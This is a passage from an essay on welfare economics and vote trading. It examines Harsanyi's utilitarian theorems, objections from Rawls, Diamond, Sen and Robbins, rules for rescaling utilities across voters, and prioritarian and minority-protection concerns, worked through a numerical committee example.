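The chooser cannot do this calculation without comparing the voters' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result step by step and shows where the comparison comes in. Premise 3 fixes the chooser's utilities for being voter 1 only up to a unit and a zero point. The zero point makes no difference, because the chance of being voter 1 is the same under every option, but the unit matters. If a = 3, the chooser thinks that voter 1 gains as much from both issues passing instead of neither (6) as voter 2 would from moving from their worst outcome to their best (−4 to 2). If a = 1, the chooser thinks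 voter 1 gains only a third as much. Assuming an equal chance of being each voter does not determine which value of a is right.

Harsanyi accepts that his conclusion depends on such comparisons, but he thinks people make them all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes and upbringing. When a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, someone has to decide who needs it most, even if they might choose badly. He adds that we already rely on other people being similar to us when we assume they have feelings at all. This is a fair answer to the objection that comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't help a committee find out whether a is 3 or 1.

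The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. His chooser knows no probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. In both versions of the example, this chooser would pick "neither passes" and so favour the trade. Rawls meant his rule for the basic institutions of a society, so he might not have applied it to a single committee vote. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Rawls's chooser might become a representative of any social class, whereas Harsanyi's might become any individual.

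Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions because it neglects the legitimate needs of anyone who is well off. If a were 100, voter 1 would lose a total of 200 from the trade and the other two would gain 2 each, yet the trade would still be better by maximin. Rawls's point about probabilities is also weaker than it looks, because Harsanyi's chooser doesn't estimate the chance of being voter 1. Harsanyi stipulates an equal chance to give everyone's interests the same weight.

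A better reason for caution is that someone who takes a gamble and loses had a chance to win, whereas voter 1 loses so that two other people can gain. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists this among the points where critics reject the argument. They deny that what is best for a group is whatever a self-interested person would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. Calculation can't settle this disagreement about premise 1.

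Real voters also know who they are. Voter 1 can see that they lose 2a from the trade, and is unlikely to be persuaded by hearing that someone else might have approved of it. Harsanyi answers that each of us has personal preferences, which guide everyday behaviour, and moral preferences, which we form in the rare moments when we make ourselves be impartial. To be impartial, we only have to try to set aside what we know about our own position. So the argument might convince voter 1 that the trade is good for the group when a = 1, but it doesn't show that voter 1 has agreed to it or would.

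### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and concerns lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, such as a coin toss between "only X passes" and "only Y passes". In Greaves's formulation, the premises are:

1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
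2. So does the group's ranking.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the group does too.

The axioms in premises 1 and 2 require a complete and consistent ranking without sudden jumps. They also require independence, meaning that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which of the two is better. Premise 3 applies the Pareto comparison before anyone knows the lottery's outcome, so economists call it ex ante Pareto.

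The theorem says that the group must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

W(x) = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>N</sub>u<sub>N</sub>(x),

where every weight is positive.

It may seem odd that premises about lotteries lead to addition. A simple case, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, shows why they do. Suppose that project P affects only Ann and project Q affects only Bob. In one lottery, both projects go ahead if a coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. In another, only P goes ahead on heads and only Q on tails. Ann has an even chance of getting P in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of getting Q. Neither of them minds which lottery the group uses, so by premise 3 the group must be indifferent too. By premise 2, the two lotteries then have the same expected utility for the group. If we set the group's utility from neither project at 0, this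 gives

½W(P and Q) = ½W(P) + ½W(Q),

so W(P and Q) = W(P) + W(Q). Premise 3 also makes the group agree with Ann about any lottery that affects only her, which means that W(P) has to be Ann's own utility from P times some positive weight.

This proof assumes that any result for Ann can be combined with any result for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. The theorem holds without it, though more than one set of weights may then fit the same ranking.

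The theorem does not say what the weights are. To see how much this leaves open, put each voter in the two-issue example on a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Voter 2's best outcome is "only X passes" and worst is "only Y passes". "Both pass" comes out at 1/3, because voter 2 finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the best outcome and a 2/3 chance of the worst. "Neither passes" comes out at 2/3. The trade therefore moves voter 2 up by 1/3. Voter 3 also moves up by 1/3, while voter 1 falls all the way from 1 to 0. The weighted sum changes by

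(w<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>)/3 − w<sub>1</sub>.

With weights of 6, 6 and 6, it falls by 2, as in the version with a = 3. With weights of 2, 6 and 6, it rises by 2, as in the version with a = 1. Both sets of weights satisfy all three premises.

Harsanyi added a fourth premise, that the group should treat all individuals' utilities symmetrically. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a similar principle: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Either premise makes the weights equal, but only once the voters' utilities are on a common scale. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts the criticism that the theorem alone supports only a weighted sum.

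### Objections to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the group's ranking should satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose the committee in the example had to pass exactly one of the two issues. Passing only X gives voters 2 and 3 utilities of 2 and −4, and passing only Y gives them −4 and 2. The sum is a − 2 either way, so by the independence axiom a coin toss between the two is as good as passing X. Diamond would say the toss is better, because it gives both voters a chance of getting 2.

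Harsanyi doubted that tossing a coin is fairer and said that, in any case, the great lottery of life had already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone. Voter 3 might reasonably reply that this doesn't justify denying them a coin toss now. A better defence of expected utility theory is to count unfairness as part of the outcome, so that losing without a toss is worse for voter 3 than losing after one. But the voters' utilities then depend on how the committee reached its decision, whereas in the standard model of vote trading they depend only on the results.

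Diamond's objection matters even for ordinary vote trades, which involve no coin tosses, because the proof derives its additive formula for riskless outcomes from an assumption about lotteries. Anyone who rejects that assumption can rank riskless outcomes in some other way. But several different sets of premises lead to a sum. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives one without assuming expected utility theory for either society or individuals. It relies on two weak dominance conditions, one across the ways a risk might turn out and the other across people. An older theorem by Marcus Fleming, which Harsanyi also used, involves no probabilities. Its main premise is that when a choice affects only two people, which option is better doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing.

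People who care about equality tend to reject the ex ante Pareto premise instead. In the lottery where both projects go ahead or neither does, Ann and Bob always end up equally well off. In the other lottery, one of them always gets a project and the other gets nothing. An egalitarian can prefer the first lottery even though Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two, and so can reject the proof's first step.

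Mistaken beliefs are also a problem for the premise. Suppose one committee member supports a dam because she is sure it will lower the price of water, and another supports it because he sells water and is sure the price will rise. They agree on the dam, but at least one of them is wrong. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that a group should defer to its members' tastes but need not defer to their beliefs about facts. Harsanyi's original theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone uses the same known probabilities, but legislators trading votes on a budget seldom do.

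### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, which the economist John Weymark later developed. The theorem is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how people choose between lotteries. Sen saw no reason to assume that these utilities also measure how well off people are.

Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and everyone's utility were its square root. A person would then be indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and a coin toss between 0 and 100, since the square root of 25 is 5 and the average of 0 and 10 is also 5. If two people both have 25, their utilities add up to 10 and their total well-being is 50. If one has 100 and the other has 0, their utilities still add up to 10, but their total well-being is 100. A group that follows the theorem would rank the two cases equally, while a utilitarian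 who adds up well-being would prefer the second. Philosophers call the group's view prioritarianism, because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put it, the theorem ties a group's attitude toward inequality to its members' attitude toward risk.

This can change whether a trade counts as an improvement. Suppose that a = 1.5 and that voters 2 and 3 choose between lotteries as if the issue they gain were worth 4 and the one they give up were worth 2. The sum of utilities then rises by 4 − 3 = 1. But if the issue they gain adds only 3 to each voter's well-being, each gains 1 instead of 2, and total well-being falls by 1.

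Harsanyi thought that critics misunderstood what the lotteries were for. If somebody pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, he takes this as evidence that winning would matter to them at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5, perhaps because they badly need a deposit for a car. Likewise, somebody who risks their life to escape a government that has barred them from university must want an education very much. These examples show how taking risks can reveal what people care about, but they don't rule out that some people are bolder than others. If so, a timid voter would be assigned different utilities from a bold voter who cares just as much.

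Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. In an analogy of hers that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow, we may know which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to side length or volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to define the scale, and Sen's question of whether utility really measures well-being has no further answer.

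Other economists still treat it as a real question. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but does not think it rescues Harsanyi's argument. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take Harsanyi's side. They start with a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions lead to a measure of welfare other than von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and that this changes the meaning of Harsanyi's theorem.

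Greaves's defence seems persuasive if choices under risk are the only evidence about intensity. It is less persuasive for a committee whose members can explain how a result would affect their jobs or health, because that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

### Gains and losses over many votes

Harsanyi's two arguments are about what a group should prefer, but a third appeals to each voter's self-interest. A committee that allows trading will have many trades, and a member who loses from one may gain from the next. If total gains are larger than total losses, everyone can expect to gain overall.

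Buchanan and Tullock approached constitutions in this way. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, chapter 6 of their book, a rational person choosing a voting rule considers that the group will sometimes decide against them. They don't have to imagine being somebody else, because nobody knows which side they will be on in future votes. *The Structure of the Models*, chapter 9, adds that people need some idea of how a rule will work before they can estimate how much they would lose under it. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) asked how many members should have to agree before a policy binds everyone. His answer, simple majority, suits a person who wants to be on the losing side as rarely as possible. Such a person considers only how often they lose, whereas the sum of utilities also includes how much each loss matters.

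Imagine that the three voters face the two-issue example again and again, with different issues each time, and that chance decides who is in voter 1's position. Two of them trade and gain 2 each, and the bystander loses 2a. Before each round, every voter can expect

2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2a = (4 − 2a)/3.

This is the same figure Harsanyi's chooser reached, but here it is a forecast of what each real voter will get per round. On average, each voter gains 2/3 per round from trading when a = 1 and loses 2/3 when a = 3. Riker and Brams's six-issue table is equivalent to three rounds with a = 3 in which each voter is the bystander once, so everyone ends up with 2 less.

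An average gain does not protect anyone from bad luck. With a = 1, a voter is worse off overall if they have been the bystander in more than half the rounds. If the rounds are independent, the chance of this falls as the number of rounds grows:

| Rounds | Chance that a given voter is worse off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 99 | 0.03% |

The voters' chances need not be exactly equal. A voter who is the bystander in a share q of the rounds gains 2(1 − q) − 2aq per round on average, which is positive if

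q < 1/(1 + a).

With a = 1, the voter gains if they are the bystander less than half the time. The limit falls to 40% at a = 1.5 and to one third at a = 2, where trading leaves the sum of utilities unchanged. A voter who is always the bystander loses 2a every round, so the argument fails for permanent minorities.

The sum can rise even when one person loses. Buchanan and Tullock's three-person road game, in the chapter hosted by Econlib, also has a version in which the repairs are worth more than they cost. If half a unit spent on any road produces benefits worth 1, the two people in the majority get 1 each and the third gets nothing. If each pair is equally likely to form the majority, everyone can expect 2/3, twice the 1/3 they started with. Buchanan and Tullock call this game "optimal" in an expectational sense, provided that the rules are fair.

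They then change the benefits to 1 for the first person's road, 1/2 for the second's and 1/4 for the third's. If each pair is still equally likely to form and nobody can make side payments, the first person can expect to end up with 2/3, the second with 1/3 and the third with 1/6. Total wealth rises from 1 to 7/6 on average, but the third person can expect to lose half of what they have. Playing the game is better than not playing if we judge by the sum, but the third person should still vote against it, even before knowing which pair will form.

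These examples show how the sum and the Pareto test are related. If all N voters have the same chance of being in each position, and being in a position means the same gain or loss for whoever is in it, each voter's expected change from a rule is

(expected change in the sum) / N.

So if the rule raises the expected sum, it raises every voter's expected utility, and adopting it is a Pareto improvement ex ante, before voters know their positions. If it lowers the expected sum, everyone should want to ban it. Individual trades still leave some voters worse off ex post, once the positions are known.

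As with the six-issue table, judging the rule this way does not require comparing utilities between people. An economist who agrees with Robbins can therefore approve of trading in the rotating example when a = 1, because it is a Pareto improvement. The sum is only a quick way of finding that improvement. Where positions are unequal, as with the three roads, the sum and the Pareto criterion give different results, and the repetition argument supports the Pareto criterion.

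The argument also works only if the issues are of roughly similar importance. Fifty small gains from road repairs will not make up for losing a vote on whether to flood one's valley. Adding up money also differs from adding up utility, because an extra dollar may be worth less to someone who already has many, a possibility that Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge but set aside. The version of the road game that only redistributes wealth, to (1/2, 1/2, 0), does not change expected wealth. But if utility is the square root of wealth, expected utility falls from about 0.58 to about 0.47, so all three would refuse to play.

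## Comparing utilities between voters

The trade in the two-issue example raises the sum of utilities by 2 if a = 1 and lowers it by 2 if a = 3. To judge the trade by the sum, we therefore have to know how large voter 1's unit of utility is compared with the units of voters 2 and 3. Many economists think nobody can know this, and some think there is no fact about how the units compare. The worry is older than modern economics. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore 2009) opens with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, remarking that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

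### Robbins and Arrow

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked an argument for redistributing income. The more money a person has, the less an extra pound matters to them. Many English economists inferred that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins replied that they had gone from comparing one person's uses of money to comparing two people's feelings, and that nothing in economics supports this step.

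Robbins explained the difference with two disagreements. If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation insisting that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this view hateful but could not show that it was wrong.

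Voter 1 could make the same claim about the trade. If a = 1 and voter 1 claims to feel everything ten times as strongly as in the stated utilities, the change in the sum goes from +2 to 4 − 20 = −16.

Robbins was milder about such comparisons than his reputation for banning them suggests. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility: A Comment*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes more of the article, in which Robbins described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and asked only that economists state their assumption openly: social welfare has risen *if* people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. (The line about inscrutable minds, often credited to Robbins, was one he quoted from the economist Jevons.) So an economist who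 follows Robbins can still say that the trade raises the sum by 2 when a = 1, if they state the assumption that the three voters' units are equal.

Arrow was less open to summing utilities. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) assumed that no measurement of utility mattered for welfare economics, so he considered only how people rank the outcomes. He proved that no method of combining these rankings into a consistent group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how its members rank those two. On Arrow's assumption, the versions with a = 1 and a = 3 are the same committee, because they differ only in voter 1's utility numbers and not in anyone's ranking.

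Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even if each voter has a cardinal utility scale, as long as we cannot compare one person's scale with another's. Arrow still saw no reason for economists to consider only Pareto improvements, which are changes that injure nobody, "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds".

### What choices between lotteries leave open

Expected utility theory might seem to supply the missing measurement, since it gets numbers from choices. But it fixes each person's scale only up to a zero and a unit. If the function u represents someone's choices between lotteries, so does

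v = αu + β

for any positive α and any β. Only the unit α affects the verdict on a trade, since β cancels out of any gain or loss.

Suppose we offer voter 1 a lottery in which both issues pass with probability p and neither passes otherwise, and ask what p would make it as good as a guarantee that only X passes. If voter 1's values are (1, 1), then 2p = 1, and if they are (3, 3), then 6p = 3, so p is 1/2 in both cases. Tripling voter 1's values triples the expected utility of every lottery, which leaves their order unchanged, so voter 1 would also answer every other question about lotteries the same way. We therefore can't determine from such answers whether the trade raises or lowers the sum of utilities.

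### Evidence about other people

Harsanyi answered that people compare one another's gains all the time. Robbins had already conceded this, but he thought people's assumptions varied so much between times and places that they had to be conventions. Such variation is weak evidence of convention, since people in different times and places have also disagreed about what causes disease. Whether new information can change a reasonable person's comparison seems more important.

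People can often judge which of two voters has more at stake. Suppose issue X is a bypass that would destroy voter 3's house and shorten voter 1's commute by a minute. Most people would say voter 3 has more at stake, but they might change their minds if they learned that voter 3 was about to sell the house to the council anyway and that voter 1 drives an ambulance.

Robbins could reply that these facts are about houses and journeys, and tell us about utility only if people in similar circumstances have similar feelings. That is true, but as Harsanyi pointed out, we already assume such similarity when we credit other people with feelings. Anyone who assumes this has a reason to doubt the man who claims that his caste feels ten times the satisfaction. That man would have to explain how people who have the same kind of body and behave in the same way could differ so much.

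But these comparisons are rough. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that many critics dispute Harsanyi's assumption that different impartial people would make the same comparisons. Two committee members who estimate a at 1 and 1.5 still agree that the trade raises the sum, but they disagree if their estimates are 1.5 and 2.5. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, most economists still side with Robbins and regard such comparisons as impossible or at least unscientific.

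### Choosing a common scale by rule

Another reply is to choose the units by a rule that treats everyone alike, rather than look for the true ones. The best-known rule, relative utilitarianism, gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up everyone's utilities. This could be a way to make Robbins's "equal capacity for satisfaction" exact.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change, they explain, is to drop the part of the independence condition that makes the group ignore how strong its members' preferences are. Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises. The axiom applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent.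 It leads to relative utilitarianism only if strength is measured as a share of the distance between each person's best and worst outcomes, since other measures lead to different rules.

In the standard model of vote trading, a voter's best package passes everything they favour and defeats everything they oppose, and their worst package does the reverse. The difference in utility between the two is the sum of the voter's intensities, so dividing each voter's values by that sum gives every voter an equal range. Voter 1's values become (1/2, 1/2), whether they were (1, 1) or (3, 3), and voter 2's become (1/3, −2/3). These are the 0-to-1 scales used earlier to illustrate Harsanyi's theorem, now with equal weights, and the trade lowers the total by 1/3. This is equivalent to setting a at 3, which makes voter 1's range of 2a equal to the traders' range of 6.

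In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of each person's utilities, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If we weight the four packages equally, this amounts to dividing each voter's values by the square root of the sum of their squares. Under this rule, the trade in the original example is also a loss, of about 0.52.

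The two rules can disagree, though. If voter 1's values stay at (1, 1) and the traders' values change to (2, −7) and (−7, 2), the traders will still make the swap, which now takes each of them from −5 to 0.

| | Voter 1's values divided by | Traders' values divided by | Voter 1's loss | Each trader's gain | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.556 | +0.11 |
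| Equal spread | 1.41 | 7.28 | 1.41 | 0.687 | −0.04 |

In the traders' units, the traders gain a total of 10 and voter 1 loses 2a, so the trade raises the sum of utilities if a is below 5. It raises the sum under equal range, where a is 4.5, but lowers it under equal spread, where a is about 5.15.

The rules give different results because they treat voters who care about several issues differently. Under equal range, each voter's rescaled intensities add up to 1. Under equal spread, the squares of the intensities add up to 1, which favours voters who spread their concern evenly. A voter who cares about only one issue gets an intensity of 1 on that issue under either rule. Voter 1, who cares equally about both issues, gets 0.5 on each under equal range but 0.71 on each under equal spread. With voter 1's intensities equal and the traders' positions symmetrical, the trade raises the total under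 equal range if the traders care more than 3 times as much about the issue they gain as about the one they give up. Under equal spread, they have to care more than 3.73 times as much. The ratio in the changed example is 3.5, so the trade raises the total under equal range but lowers it under equal spread.

Sen objected in 1970 that equal range is only one of several rules that treat people symmetrically. He suggested setting the worst outcome at 0 and making the utilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. With separable preferences and all packages included, his rule agrees with equal range, because each voter's average utility is halfway between their best and worst. Equal spread is a more serious alternative. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend it with a "principle of equal say". They prove that equal spread follows from plausible ways of making this principle precise, but they call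 their conclusion tentative. They also object that equal range depends only on the best and worst outcomes, and so gives too much influence to voters whose utilities cluster near the top and bottom of their range. The traders in the changed example are a little like this, with utilities of 2 and 0 at one end and −5 and −7 at the other.

Both rules can give different answers when the agenda changes. Suppose an issue Z that everyone supports is added to the example with the original traders, whose values are (2, −4) and (−4, 2). Voter 1 values Z at 4 and the others value it at 1 each. Z passes unanimously with or without the swap, and everyone's values for X and Y stay the same. But voter 1's range rises from 2 to 6 and the traders' ranges rise from 6 to 7. Voter 1 now loses only 2/6 from the swap on X and Y and the traders gain 2/7 each, so the total rises by about 0.24 instead of falling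 by 0.33. Under equal spread, the change in the total also goes from −0.52 to +0.40.

Someone who favours these rules might welcome the change, because voter 1's view on Z shows that voter 1 considers X and Y fairly unimportant. That seems right, but it means that a voter's influence on X and Y depends on which other issues are on the list. Dhillon and Mertens begin their abstract with a quotation acknowledging that comparisons based only on people's preferences must violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would set the scale across all the decisions a person might face, so that some decisions can matter more to one person than to another. They admit this would be much harder in practice.

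A more basic problem with using either rule to measure the sum of utilities is that rescaling ignores evidence about how much each voter cares. If we had excellent evidence that a was 1 and that voter 1 cared less than the others about nearly everything, rescaling would still reject a trade that raises the sum. A committee might still want to rescale so that a member who feels strongly about everything doesn't dominate the rest. That is a reasonable aim, but the committee would be applying a standard of equal influence and shouldn't present the result as a measurement of who gains most.

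### Payoffs, survey answers and exaggeration

In most laboratory experiments on vote trading, as Jones points out, researchers assign the utilities themselves. Adding up participants' payoffs assumes that a dollar matters equally to all of them, however much they have already won. This is a mild assumption when the stakes are small and values are assigned at random. A student who badly needs the money is as likely to be a trader as a bystander, so such differences should roughly average out over many groups. The totals can show how well a trading procedure serves the values that the researchers chose, but they don't measure how strongly real legislators feel.

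Surveys collect data on real preferences, but their answer scales build in comparisons between voters. Suppose respondents can support or oppose a measure slightly, moderately or strongly, and a researcher scores these answers as 1, 2 and 3 in either direction. Two people who answer "strongly" then count the same, even if one would lose a farm and the other would be briefly annoyed. When a measure passes by 4 votes to 1, defeating it raises the sum only if the opponent cares more than four times as much as the average supporter. Because the highest score is only three times the lowest, the survey could never show that defeating such a measure would raise the sum. Jones's model has a similar limit, since each voter's value on any issue must lie between −1 and 1.

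People have little reason to lie in an anonymous survey, but voters have a reason when their answers decide the result. Rescaling removes the crudest way to lie, because multiplying every value by ten leaves the rescaled values unchanged. Voters can still gain by lying about which issues matter most to them.

In the changed example, the traders are at (2, −7) and (−7, 2). If the committee passes each issue whose rescaled total is positive, then under equal range X gets 0.5 from voter 1, 0.22 from voter 2 and −0.78 from voter 3, for a total of −0.06. Y gets the same total, so both fail and voter 1 gets nothing. If voter 1 instead claims to care about X and Y in the proportion 6 to 4, X's total rises to 0.04 and it passes.

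Under equal spread, both issues pass narrowly when everyone is honest, leaving voter 2 with −5. By claiming to care only about Y, voter 2 can defeat both and get 0. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every rescaling method that respects the Pareto criterion is vulnerable to lying, except letting one person dictate. Charging voters money for influence, or having them spend points from a fixed budget, would give them a reason not to exaggerate, though the amount of money a voter will pay also depends on what they can afford.

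### How much the scale matters

We can sometimes tell whether a trade raises the sum of utilities without knowing exactly how to compare the voters' units. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) complained that economists had considered only the two extremes of comparing people's welfare fully or not at all. In one of his examples, the burning of Rome, we cannot say exactly how much Nero enjoyed the fire, but most of us are confident that he gained less than the other Romans lost in total.

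To put this into numbers, let w<sub>i</sub> be the size of voter i's unit on a common scale, and let d<sub>i</sub> be the change in voter i's utility in their own units. The change in the sum is

w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>d<sub>N</sub>.

We consider every set of weights we think possible, rather than choosing one. If the weighted total of gains and losses is positive for all of them, the change raises the sum. If it is positive for some and negative for others, we don't know whether the change raises the sum. If only one set of weights is possible, this method is the same as taking an ordinary sum. If every positive weight is possible, we can be sure of the answer only when no voter gains while another loses, which is the Pareto comparison.

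For the two-issue example, with voter 1's values measured in voter 1's own units, the change is 2w<sub>2</sub> + 2w<sub>3</sub> − 2aw<sub>1</sub>. This is positive when w<sub>1</sub> is less than 2/a times the average of w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>3</sub>. Applying the same calculation to earlier examples gives these ranges:

| Change | Effect on the sum with equal units | The effect has the same sign as long as |
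|---|---|---|
| Two-issue trade, a = 1 | Rises by 2 | Voter 1's unit is less than 2 times the traders' average |
| Two-issue trade, a = 3 | Falls by 2 | Voter 1's unit is more than 2/3 of the traders' average |
| The club's 41 members win the issue they care about | Rises by 350 | The other 60 members' average unit is less than 6.8 times that of the 41 |
| 51 of 101 voters pass only their own projects, H = 60L | Falls by 2,040L | The outsiders' average unit is more than 1/5 of the insiders' |
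| All three swaps in Riker and Brams's original table | Falls by 6 | Every unit is positive |
| Three voters trade in a ring to pass all their projects | Rises by 3 | Every unit is positive |

In the last two cases, all the voters lose or all of them gain, so even someone who rejects every comparison between people can accept the result. The two cases with 101 voters require only a very loose comparison. The 51 voters' bargain lowers the sum unless the insiders' units are on average at least five times the size of the outsiders', which is hard to believe without some special reason.

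The two-issue trade leaves less room for error. Many people would hesitate to rule out that voter 1 feels things twice as strongly as the other two, so the case for the trade with a = 1 is only moderately strong.

The hardest cases are close votes in large committees. When a vote is 51 to 50, reversing it raises the sum if the minority cares just 2% more on average than the majority. Errors in the units partly cancel out in groups of this size, but if all the voters have the same measured intensity and their true units vary independently by about 30%, the ratio between the two sides' average units will still typically be off by about 6%. A measured difference of 2% or 3% would then be too small to show whether reversing the vote helps the group.

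## Who loses, and which preferences should count

Even if a committee could measure every voter's utility on a common scale, some members might object to a trade that raises the sum. They might think that the losses fall on the wrong people, or that part of the gain should not count.

### The worst-off voter

Sen and Williams (1982) object in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that adding up utilities ignores whose they are. They write that people then matter to the total no more than individual petrol tanks matter to a country's petrol consumption figures.

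Two standards discussed earlier depend on who gains and who loses. Maximin ranks outcomes by their lowest utility, and prioritarian standards give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

A prioritarian standard does this by applying a function f to each utility before adding:

P(x) = f(u<sub>1</sub>(x)) + … + f(u<sub>N</sub>(x)),

where f always rises, but more and more slowly. The square root is an example. A person who goes from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, and a better-off person has to go from 4 to 9 to add the same amount.

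The trade in the two-issue example is good by the maximin criterion even when a = 3 and the sum of utilities falls, because it raises the lowest utility from −2 to 0.

But these utilities come only from X and Y, and people who care about the worst off usually mean worst off in life as a whole. With a = 3, the result depends on what else the voters have:

| Well-being from everything else | Before the trade | After the trade | Change in the sum | Lowest level |
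|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 16, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 10 | −2 | Rises from 8 to 10 |
| 1, 20, 20 | 7, 18, 18 | 1, 20, 20 | −2 | Falls from 7 to 1 |

If voter 1 is already much worse off than the others, the trade is bad by maximin. This is true even with a = 1, when the sum rises by 2 but voter 1 falls from 3 to 1. To apply maximin, a committee therefore has to know how well off its members are compared with one another, which a debate about roads and bridges is unlikely to reveal. The committee doesn't need to know this to tell whether the trade raises the sum, because whatever the voters have from elsewhere is the same before and after. But maximin doesn't require anyone to compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss.

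The prioritarian answer can depend on the voters' level of well-being even when they all start at the same level. Suppose that f is the square root, a = 3 and each voter has well-being b from everything else. If b is 3, the trade raises the prioritarian total from 5 to about 5.2. If b is 10, the total falls from about 9.7 to 9.5. The trade raises the total when b is below 49/12, or about 4.1, and lowers it when b is above that. When everyone is well off, a loss of 2 leaves no one badly off, and the prioritarian standard is closer to the sum. Unlike maximin, it also takes account of very large losses. If a were 100, the trade would lower the prioritarian total for any b that keeps everyone's well-being from going below zero.

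Utilitarians often reply that the sum already favours the poor, because an extra dollar matters less to someone rich. Hovenkamp (1990), in *Legislation, Well-Being, and Public Choice*, imagines a policy that gives ten wealthy people $100 each and costs ten poor people $90 each. It raises total wealth by $100, but if a dollar is worth twice as much to the poor, their loss is equivalent to $1,800 for the wealthy, who gain only $1,000, so total utility falls. This is a good argument against adding up dollars, but it doesn't apply to the two-issue example, where the numbers are already utilities. Prioritarians think that a unit of utility itself counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, which utilitarians have to deny.

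### Minorities that always lose

A voter who loses every issue has no pivotal vote and so has nothing to offer in a trade.

Such a voter can still benefit from other people's trades. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 support issue X, voters 1, 2 and 4 support issue Y, and voter 5 opposes both. Without trading, both pass by 3 to 2. If voter 3 cares more about Y and voter 4 cares more about X, voter 3 can agree to vote against X in exchange for voter 4 voting against Y. Both issues then fail, and voter 5 gets the preferred outcome on each without giving up a vote.

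Vote trading can help a minority only if members of the majority disagree about something. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, study committees in which the same people support every proposal and the same people oppose every one. They call the smaller group a systematic minority. Trading can't help such a minority. Vetoes and supermajority requirements don't solve the problem either, because the two sides would then block each other on every issue.

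In Casella and colleagues' model, each voter gets 1 from every issue that goes their way and 0 from every other issue, so preferences don't differ in intensity. Every outcome is Pareto efficient, since changing any result hurts one of the groups. The outcome in which the majority wins every issue is the Condorcet winner and has the highest sum of utilities. Casella and colleagues nevertheless think that the minority should win sometimes. They justify this with a prioritarian welfare function but don't choose a particular one.

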